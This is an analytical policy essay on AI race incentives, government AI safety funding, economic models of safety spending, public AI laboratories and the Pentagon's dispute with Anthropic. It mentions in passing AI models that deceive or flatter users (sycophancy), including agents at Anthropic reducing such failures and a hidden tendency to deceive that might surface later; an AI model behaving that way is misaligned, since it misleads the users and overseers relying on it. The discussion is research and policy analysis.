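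The announcement is evidence that a newly listed company can slow down without waiting for its rivals. In October, Mowshowitz took the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would pace development only if the whole industry did. The dates also fit a less flattering interpretation, that the company waited until it had investors' money before telling them about the delay.

Nobody can settle the question by counting delayed releases and rushed tests. Companies announce their delays, which make them look responsible, but the public usually learns of rushed testing only through leaks.

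### Why staff resigned

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned that September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The State of AI reports that he called Anthropic's safety work sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models low-risk.

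David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company by early October, calling its culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

Both men saw decisions that outsiders can't see. But people who resign in protest are likely to be among the most worried, and their two accounts can't establish what thousands of colleagues think. Coxon's explanation is about competitors and Robinson's is about culture, so neither is direct evidence about investors.

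### A race in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people still take risks without investors. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simplified AI race in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. From the fifth round on, each race had a 20% chance of ending after every round, so the average race would last nine rounds.

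*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the game and set out its scoring. An Unsafe move earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2.0 against an Unsafe one, while a Safe move earned 1.0 and 0.6 respectively. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 points, and tied players shared it. But a winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A loser kept the points from each round without facing this risk.

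The prize gives players a strong incentive to take a small risk. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who always chooses Safe has a 10% chance of losing everything but otherwise wins outright, and averages about 99 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each averages about 7.

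The data supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices.

The finding in the paper's title came from exploratory analysis, which the researchers turned to after their predictions failed. Patterns found this way are more likely to be flukes. The best-supported pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, with odds about 80% higher in the fullest statistical model. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had last chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant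 when the researchers excluded each player's first move.

Every pair played under the same competitive rules, so the experiment can't show that more competition causes more risk-taking. Unsafe moves also had a higher payoff in every round, which would have tempted players even without a prize to win. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt rivals and the public. Still, players tended to copy their rivals, which fits what Hassabis and Amodei said in January about pausing.

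Pham and colleagues, two of whom wrote the human study, then had language models play the game in races of two to five players. They tested seven model versions, first using 41 short questions to check whether each understood the rules. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the race or miscalculate their expected winnings. When the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic, some later choices changed. The models followed no common strategy, and adding players did not consistently make them more or less cautious. This study is also exploratory, and its results are a reason not to use language models to predict how companies would behave in a race.

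### Money, rivalry, mission and ambition

Anthropic's outside shareholders can't outvote its founders, so the founders can't blame them for the company's speed. The founders may still need the shareholders' money, but they also have their own reasons to move fast. According to Mowshowitz, the business plan in the S-1 centers on having AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anyone who believes a careful company should be at the frontier has a reason to race even with unlimited funds.

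Anthropic has also turned down business on principle. Nolan reports that it refused to allow the US military unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Revenue evidently doesn't decide everything the company does, but its record is more mixed when the choice is whether to let a rival take the lead.

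Google can pay for much of its AI work from its advertising business, so it has less need than OpenAI to impress new investors before its next round of spending. It still competes at the frontier, which suggests that rivalry would keep companies moving fast even if they didn't rely on investors. Rivalry and reliance on investors also reinforce each other. Each company needs so much capital partly because its rivals are spending so much, and the rivals can spend it because investors back them as well.

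Experts take the danger of racing seriously but have not separated its causes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. "Competitive dynamics" came joint first for severity, with an estimated 16.6% chance of catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. The definition covered companies and states racing for strategic or economic advantage, so the rating doesn't show how much investors contribute.

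Better data could separate the explanations, because they predict different things about when companies shorten their tests.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Need for capital | Testing gets shorter before a company raises money and longer afterwards, even when no rival has launched anything. |
| Rivalry | Testing gets shorter after a rival's launch, even at companies with plenty of cash. |
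| Belief in the mission | A company hurries most when a rival that it considers careless is ahead. |
| Personal ambition | The pace changes when a company's leaders change, while its finances and rivals stay the same. |

To check these predictions, researchers would need to know when each developer started and finished testing every model, including models it never released. They would also need to know which tests the safety staff requested but did not get, and how much cash the company had at the time. Listed companies already publish their cash holdings every quarter. Outside evaluators with access like METR's could collect the rest, or a law could require developers to disclose it. Even then, the answer might be uncertain for years. There are only a few frontier developers, and a rival's launch tends to hurt a company's revenue just when it needs to impress investors, which makes it hard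 to separate the effect of competition from that of reliance on investors.

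## What do governments spend on AI safety, and should they spend more?

Governments can fund safety research that doesn't have to help a company raise capital or keep up with a rival. They probably spend a few hundred million dollars a year on such research worldwide. The total is uncertain because many agencies share the work and some don't report it separately.

Britain publishes the clearest figures. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, plans to give AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If ministers spread this over the same four years, AISI's yearly budget will be £90 million.

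The table lists the main amounts that governments have announced.

| Programme | Amount | When | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | £66 million | 2025/26 | Tests of frontier models and research on reducing their risks |
| UK: AISI | £60 million a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | The same |
| UK: AISI, extra money | £120 million | Announced October 2026 | More of the same work |
| UK: AISI Challenge Fund | £5 million | Launched 2025 | Grants of up to £200,000 for outside researchers |
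| UK: AISI Alignment Project | £15 million | Launched July 2025 | Grants and computing time for research on keeping AI under human control |
| UK: Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Launched 2024 | Mathematical methods for guaranteeing that an AI system is safe in a given use |
| UK: AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Announced October 2026 | A national laboratory for biological threats |
| US: AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2024 | Model testing and standards |
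| US: NIST and MITRE | $20 million | Announced 2025 | Standards and tools for AI cybersecurity |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Research and testing |

Some of these amounts overlap. AISI runs the Challenge Fund (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*) as part of its own work. Companies, charities and other governments contribute to the Alignment Project. Safeguarded AI belongs to ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research with a total budget of at least £1 billion over the four years to 2030 (Times Higher Education, *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*). The figure for NIST (the US standards institute that houses CAISI) and the non-profit MITRE comes from Longterm Wiki.

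The EU AI Office is missing from the table because it is part of the European Commission, which makes its safety spending hard to separate from the rest. The same problem arises for Japan's institute, which is part of a government IT agency, and South Korea's, which is part of a state electronics laboratory.

Several US agencies fund safety work within broader programmes. FAS's *Trust Issues*, an analysis of the National Science Foundation's AI funding, found that about 6% went to robustness (how reliably systems behave under attack or in unfamiliar conditions). Interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and fairness received about 2% each. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, has published a list of research challenges for AI Forge, a programme on security and reliability.

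The totals also depend on what counts as AI safety. The security spending in Britain's October plan includes £70 million for a centre on software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a "cyber shield", according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Both projects may limit the damage from AI-assisted attacks without making any model safer. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for the plan's biosecurity lab, twice the government's contribution.

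### Public budgets and company budgets

*When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) estimated that worldwide spending on alignment research, including by companies, was less than $400 million a year. Alignment research is research on keeping AI systems under human control. Fox started from an earlier estimate of $176 million for companies, universities and charities, added $100 million for all the government institutes, and left a generous margin for error. The $100 million now looks low, since AISI's £66 million alone is worth almost $90 million.

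Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, they spent as much as AISI's annual budget in less than two hours. But capital spending buys buildings and chips that last for years and also run online shops, advertising and ordinary cloud services, while safety research mostly needs salaries and computing time. Some of the chips are used for safety research, as in Anthropic's 6% estimate.

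Safety work also doesn't have to cost as much as capability work, just as inspecting a bridge costs far less than building one. Britain's budget offers a closer comparison, because the same government set both its safety and its capability spending. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that AISI's £240 million for the four years to 2030 is 12% of the £2 billion for the government's AI action plan. The same settlement provided up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, about twice AISI's share.

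*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for more public and private money because investment in capabilities still outpaces safety efforts. The gap is real, but how much a government should spend depends on what extra money would achieve and whether companies would have paid for the same work anyway.

### Which safety research needs public money?

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (March 2025), applies the public-good argument for safety research to countries as well as companies. Countries, like companies, can free-ride by waiting for others to pay for the research.

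Free-riding need not stop every government from funding AI safety. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a powerful state may gain enough from a public good to pay for it alone. The United States could be in this position, since an AI catastrophe would threaten its whole population.

The argument that research benefits outsiders applies to all AI research, not just safety research, and CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* uses it to support federal funding for AI research in general. The reason to put safety first is that capability research already attracts enormous private investment, and more of that research may add to the danger.

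Companies have private reasons to fund some safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training, which makes such accidents rarer, although each new batch of training data helps less than the last.

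In this model, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which helps it take business from the others. The provider may spend too little, because its improvements benefit every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit through fees. Tsoy considers only errors with fairly small consequences, not catastrophic risks, for which the commercial reward for safety is likely to be weaker.

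Even with ordinary products, companies benefit from an improvement only if somebody notices it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that customers and investors cannot tell which companies have invested in responsible AI, so those companies can't charge more for it. This problem is smaller for failures that customers can see, such as a coding assistant deleting their files, but it is serious for a hidden tendency to deceive, which might not appear until a model is much more powerful.

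The market is also likely to neglect exploratory research, such as attempts to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that researchers must spend heavily before they have any results, and that competitors can then copy what they find. If the law made developers buy insurance from an insurer they jointly own, the insurer could fund research that benefits every member, so taxpayers might not have to pay for all of it.

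Governments get the most from funding work that no company would pay for. Independent tests are one example, since a developer has little reason to fund a test that might embarrass it. Fox mentions a proposal to give companies tax credits for alignment research, but the credits would partly reward them for work they would have done anyway.

ARI, a US advocacy group, argues that public money need not displace private money. It cites the National Institutes of Health, whose funding increased the number of biotechnology patents without reducing private investment. That is encouraging, but AI safety may differ because companies can sell patented drugs and usually can't sell a published safety test.

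Safety research can also make models more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues warn. For example, a better method for making a model follow instructions also makes the model a better product. Funders would need to consider this when deciding what to support and publish.

### How much would be worth spending?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value that US agencies put on preventing a death, about $10 million, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death. By the same reasoning, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person.

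That is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States, about $85,000, but people could spread the payments over time. If the danger comes in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate, before considering whether the spending works. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to respond to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He accepts that the pandemic response may not have been the right size.

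Next, Jones considers how effective the spending would be. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1−s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so a V of $10 million is about 180 years of consumption. η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Even if η is only 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, which means spending just under 1.8% of GDP.

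In the full model, η varies with spending, because the first improvements cost less than later ones. Jones assumes a baseline risk of 1% over ten years, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. With these assumptions, he finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table gives his results when he changes one assumption at a time.

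| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk, instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
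| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk from 0% to 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, where the risk was typically low and hard to reduce.

These results seem too high by Jones's own valuation. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and removing that half would be worth $50,000 a person. Spread over ten years, that is about 6% of GDP a year. Yet in the model, people spend 15.8% of GDP a year to remove only two thirds of that half. The March 2025 draft appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of only one year's.

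If all ten years of costs are counted and the other baseline assumptions are unchanged, the best amount to spend on a 1% risk is zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. A 5% risk would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year. A 10% risk would justify 15.8%, because a tenfold higher risk exactly offsets the correction. AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%, but they do not refer to a single decade.

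The corrected model doesn't show that governments should spend nothing if they think the risk is 1%. Jones set the effectiveness of the first dollar by guessing what a whole year's GDP could achieve. A field that receives a few hundred million dollars a year may still have much cheaper ways to reduce risk, which his formula would miss.

### What would a research programme have to achieve?

Break-even analysis instead starts with a budget and calculates how much good the money would have to do to justify the cost. According to Society Speaks (2026), a public discussion site, the 2026 study *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* applies this method to a large US programme under a range of assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. In an October 2025 report, the US research organisation RAND examined a similar question for several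 ways to prevent or respond to AI risks.

Suppose the United States spent $10 billion a year on AI safety research for ten years. If 340 million American lives are worth $10 million each, the programme would pay for itself by reducing the probability of extinction by about 1 in 34,000. This ignores people in other countries and all future generations. But if the worst plausible outcome were a disaster costing $1 trillion, the programme would have to reduce its probability by 10 percentage points, which is a large reduction to expect from research.

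A programme of $100 million a year would need to reduce the probability of the $1 trillion disaster by only 0.1 percentage points. So somebody who dismisses the risk of extinction could still support a budget several times CAISI's, but reject one of $10 billion. Somebody who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction could easily justify even $10 billion, provided the research had some chance of working.

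Better estimates of the damage would help settle such disagreements. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers could probably estimate the cost of a long power cut fairly well, but would find it much harder to estimate how much a research grant reduces the chance of one.

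Fox proposes that 11 countries that have created or promised AI safety institutes contribute an extra 1% of their government research spending to a Global Alignment Fund. He calculates that this would increase the world's alignment spending almost tenfold, to nearly $4 billion a year. He argues that even if a large, well-funded effort failed to find a way to control advanced AI, governments would learn something important about whether to allow it.

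### Can governments spend the money well?

A tenfold increase in spending would quickly run into a shortage of experienced researchers. If each one cost $500,000 a year, including computing time, $3.5 billion would pay for 7,000 of them. Governments could not hire that many at once without lowering their standards or taking people from developers' own safety teams. Moving a researcher from Anthropic to AISI might make the work more independent, but it wouldn't increase the total number of researchers.

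The shortage of qualified people is a reason to increase budgets gradually and to spend some of the money on training. Governments can also recruit from neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity and statistics. They would have to commit funds for several years, since few people will change careers for a twelve-month grant.

Choosing good projects may be harder than finding applicants. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and one below it, so funders can't yet leave the choice to AI.

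The human score also suggests that experts often disagree about which project is better. A funder who expects to make many mistakes should support a variety of approaches and stop the ones that disappoint. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists which areas of reliability and security research to prioritise. Surveys like this can reduce the influence of any one reviewer, though they may favour ideas that are already popular.

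Prizes avoid some of the problem. In testimony to a US House committee, Jason Matheny recommended them because they pay only for results, spare researchers from writing applications, and attract small businesses that wouldn't normally seek a grant. They work best when success is easy to judge, as with a tool meant to catch a known kind of cheating. They are less suitable for exploratory research, where nobody can specify the result in advance and researchers need money before they find anything.

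Funders influence what researchers study. In 2025 both Britain and the United States removed "safety" from their institutes' names, and Britain announced that its institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A researcher who depends on such an institute for funding may avoid questions that ministers dislike. Companies can influence public research too. Eight frontier AI companies attended the workshop where DARPA and other agencies sought agreement on the challenges for AI Forge. The companies know where their models fail, but they may not suggest the questions they least want outsiders to answer.

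No funder is free of such interests, so it helps to have several. ARIA's programme directors choose its projects themselves, and its budget runs for several years, which gives them some protection from a change of minister. International funds such as the Alignment Project make it harder for any one government to end a line of research.

AI agents may soon ease the shortage of researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes how agents did alignment research at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

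Cheaper research doesn't necessarily call for a smaller budget. In Jones's table, the best level of spending falls when money becomes much more effective, because less of it achieves most of what the research can, but it also falls when money becomes much less effective, because the research isn't worth funding. A safety method is useful only if it is ready before the model that needs it, so a government that waits for agents to make the work cheaper still could get the method too late.

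The agents in this study worked on failures that researchers had already defined and could measure. Somebody still has to discover new failures, decide which ones matter and check that an apparent solution does more than pass the test. As agents take over more of the routine experiments, governments should probably spend a larger share of their safety funding on computing time for independent researchers and on the few people who are good at choosing problems and checking results.

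## What happens when the state funds, buys or builds the AI itself?

Governments often spend more on making AI capable than on making it safe, as Britain does. They also subsidise the chips and electricity that AI needs, guarantee loans, buy shares, sign contracts with developers and occasionally build models themselves. All of this can change how fast AI develops. The table gives a recent case of each.

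| Form of support | Case | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised computing power | In July 2025 Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that gives researchers free computing time. | £225 million |
| Cheap finance for energy | In November 2025 the US Energy Department lent money to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft has agreed to buy the power. | $1 billion |
| Loan guarantee | In October 2025 the same department guaranteed a utility's borrowing for new power lines in five states. | $1.6 billion |
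| Ownership stake | In August 2025 the US government took 9.9% of Intel, which makes chips. | $8.9 billion |
| Government contracts | In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. | Up to $200 million each |
| Public laboratory | In September 2025 Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open language model. | About 20 million francs, plus over 10 million hours of chip time, for the wider programme |

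### Subsidies, guarantees and stakes

Cheaper computing power speeds up whoever receives it. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips and mostly serves academics, including safety researchers, so it does little to advance frontier AI. In February 2025 the European Union announced a €20 billion fund for much larger facilities, called "AI gigafactories", with around 100,000 advanced chips each. That is enough to train very large models, so the facilities could help new companies compete to build frontier models.

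*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models how the price of compute affects safety. Cheaper compute leads developers to build more powerful systems, which reduces safety if powerful systems are much harder to make safe. But a big enough subsidy to a single developer can produce any level of safety, because that developer then has enough money both to win the race and to be careful. A government that tried this would have to pick the right company, give it a lead that no rival could close, and trust it to spend the money on safety.

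Loans and guarantees for energy act more slowly because power lines and reactors take years to finish. These projects also serve homes and factories as well as data centers. With a guarantee, the taxpayer repays the lender if the borrower can't, so the lender charges less interest. American Electric Power, the utility in the table, expected to save its customers about $275 million over the life of its loan.

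A guarantee on a developer's own debts would affect its pace more directly, because taxpayers would bear part of the loss if the developer built too much too soon. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for financing chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and chief executive Sam Altman said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centers. Cheap borrowing might also help a developer survive a long delay, but it would still have to worry about rivals.

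Shares can give a government votes as well as profits. In the Intel deal, the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, so it has little power to demand anything about safety, but it still gains when Intel sells more chips. A state that owned part of a frontier developer would lose money whenever its own safety rules delayed a profitable model. Some foreign governments already have this kind of financial interest. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, for example, joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025.

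### When more resources make a race safer

Giving every developer more money could make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on how many developers there are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows this with a model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe that would hurt every firm.

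If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, each firm puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off, on average, if anyone achieves AGI. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda's explanation that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

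For n identical firms, a simplified version of the condition for being below the critical number is

(1 − p) × V/n > p × D

Here p is the probability that AGI causes a catastrophe, V is the value of winning, and D is what each firm loses in a catastrophe. The left side is a firm's average gain, since it has a 1 in n chance of winning a prize that is worth something only if no catastrophe happens. The right side is its average loss. Adding firms shrinks the gain and raises p, so the loss eventually exceeds the gain.

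Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it reduces the risk when the number of firms is below the critical number and increases it when the number is above. Below the critical number, firms want AGI to arrive, and a well-funded firm can get there fairly soon even if it spends heavily on safety, so it gives up little by being careful. Above it, firms would prefer AGI never to arrive, and holding back helps them only by delaying it. If their rivals are well funded too, holding back delays AGI very little.

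An example with invented numbers, much simpler than the paper's model, shows the reversal. Suppose each firm would gain as much from winning as it would lose in a catastrophe, and the probability of catastrophe is half the share of the winner's budget that goes to speed. A firm that spent everything on speed would need ten years on average with a small budget, or one year with a budget ten times larger. Firms discount the future at 10% a year, and each chooses the share to spend on speed that suits it best, given what the others do.

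| Firms | Each firm's average gain from AGI, as a share of the prize (small budgets) | Risk of catastrophe, small budgets | Risk, large budgets | Average wait, small budgets | Average wait, large budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 21% | 12% | 24 years | 4.3 years |
| 2 | 15% | 23% | 21% | 11 years | 14 months |
| 3 | 0% | 25% | 25% | 6.7 years | 8 months |
| 5 | −13% | 27% | 28% | 3.7 years | 4 months |

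The critical number of firms here is three. Larger budgets help a lot with one firm, help slightly with two, and do slight harm with five. If each firm lost only half the value of the prize in a catastrophe, the critical number would be four.

Dziuda concludes that governments might limit the number of competitors and support the rest. In the example, replacing five poor firms with two rich ones cuts the risk from 27% to 21%, but it also shortens the wait for AGI from 3.7 years to 14 months. The paper measures the risk once AGI arrives, but a shorter wait leaves everyone else less time to learn how to make AI safe. That learning is the main benefit of delay in Gan's model, so a subsidy that reduces risk in Dziuda's model could increase it in Gan's.

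The effect of adding firms is uncertain. Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further ones make the players less reckless, presumably because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize. Moving from one developer to two is dangerous in both models, but they differ on the effect of adding a fourth or fifth.

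It's also hard to tell whether today's industry is above the critical number. Some executives warn that AI could be catastrophic while investing billions in it, which is how firms above that number would behave. But they may also be investing because they believe their own company can manage the danger and gain from AGI. A government can be fairly confident that subsidising every developer would speed them up, but not that it would make them safer.

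### The case for a public laboratory

A state could also build advanced AI itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry", a government-backed project that puts safety ahead of speed, can improve welfare in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, such a project would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

Whether competitors respond that way may depend on what they get if the public laboratory wins. Suppose a public laboratory joins the two firms with large budgets in the example, and has the same budget but spends only 20% of it on speed. If the firms get nothing when the laboratory wins, each becomes slightly less careful and raises the share of its budget spent on speed from 42% to 45%. The overall risk still falls from 21% to 20%, because the careful laboratory sometimes finishes first. If the laboratory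 divides the prize equally between the firms when it wins, each cuts that share to 39%, and the risk falls to 18%.

This is a reason for a public laboratory to share its results, which a private company usually can't do without hurting its business. Without investors, the laboratory could also leave a model unreleased for a year, publish embarrassing test results, and pursue research that might take a decade to produce useful results.

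Supporters often point to CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose member states share its costs and discoveries. They approved its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994, and it started running in 2008, a wait few private investors would have accepted.

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for quite different plans:

- Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, compared the EU's gigafactories to CERN. They would mainly supply computing power to researchers and companies, who could use it to race.
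- The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed a laboratory for trustworthy AI in January 2025. It estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years.
- A 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium would let one international laboratory develop the most advanced AI and stop everyone else from doing so.

Only the consortium would end the race, and it would need a worldwide ban that governments could enforce. The think tank's laboratory would have to compete with private companies on a budget of about €3 billion a quarter, less than Anthropic spent on short-notice compute alone in the third quarter of 2026.

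The Swiss programme is much smaller. The universities behind its model, Apertus, published the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), the training methods and details of the training data, so outside researchers can study it more thoroughly than a typical commercial model. But Apertus was never close to the frontier, so it gives OpenAI and Google no reason to change their pace.

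### The case against a public laboratory

A public laboratory may become just another competitor. If the one in the example chose its speed as the private firms do, it would be a third racer, and the risk would rise from 21% to 25%. Politicians who had spent €35 billion would probably want results before the next election. The US space programme worked to a similar deadline after President Kennedy promised a Moon landing by the end of the 1960s. Three astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967, and critics partly blamed the rush.

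Governments may also want the technology for military reasons. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that even governments that take safety seriously may be reluctant to slow development at home if other countries don't adopt similar measures. Being free of investors would do little to protect a laboratory from such pressure, and military secrecy would prevent it from sharing its results.

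Some of these problems would be smaller if a public project replaced private ones instead of competing with them. *Should there be just one western AGI project* points out that merging the Western projects would end racing among them and might make their models easier to protect from theft. The effect on China is harder to predict, because the United States could speed up or slow down after a merger, and China might speed up in response. A merger would also end any competition between Western developers to be the safest.

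Merging AI development into one project also creates a single point of failure. If the project's leaders misjudged a danger, no other laboratory would be able to notice, and a spy who got in could steal everything at once. Whoever controlled the project would also have enormous power. These risks make it hard to support a merged project without strong outside checks on the government running it.

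### The state as customer

Government contracts give developers revenue and a reason to meet the buyer's timetable. A Pentagon strategy memo from January 2026 made speed an explicit requirement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the military to have access to the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he considered moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". A developer that wants these contracts has less reason to spend extra months on testing.

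Governments can also use purchasing to favour safety, but officials set the conditions and may have other priorities. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

The government's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance is the clearest case of a public customer pressing a developer to relax its safeguards. After months of negotiation failed, Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Altman said OpenAI's agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance, so the deal doesn't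 prove OpenAI dropped its safeguards.

The government argued that a supplier should not be able to limit military operations. Its lawyers told one court that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon can't inspect them as it would hardware. Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could cause an operation to fail, for instance if a model shut down unexpectedly. This is a real concern for a military that depends on software it does not control.

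Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also accused the government of punishing it for its opinions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the designation cost the company billions of dollars in lost business, according to Anthropic.

Hegseth had used two different laws, which led to separate cases, and the courts disagreed. In August, District Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation as illegal retaliation. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. She also blocked Trump's ban on federal agencies using Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Her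 ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority considered it reasonable given Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that have shown no hostility or bad motive.

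The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was too small to give the department much leverage. It was worth at most $200 million, about 0.3% of the company's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The attempt to cut Anthropic off from other agencies and contractors threatened far more of its income. Anthropic kept its restrictions and still found many investors, but a smaller developer that relied on government work might have given in.

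## What would a regulator do, and what exists already?

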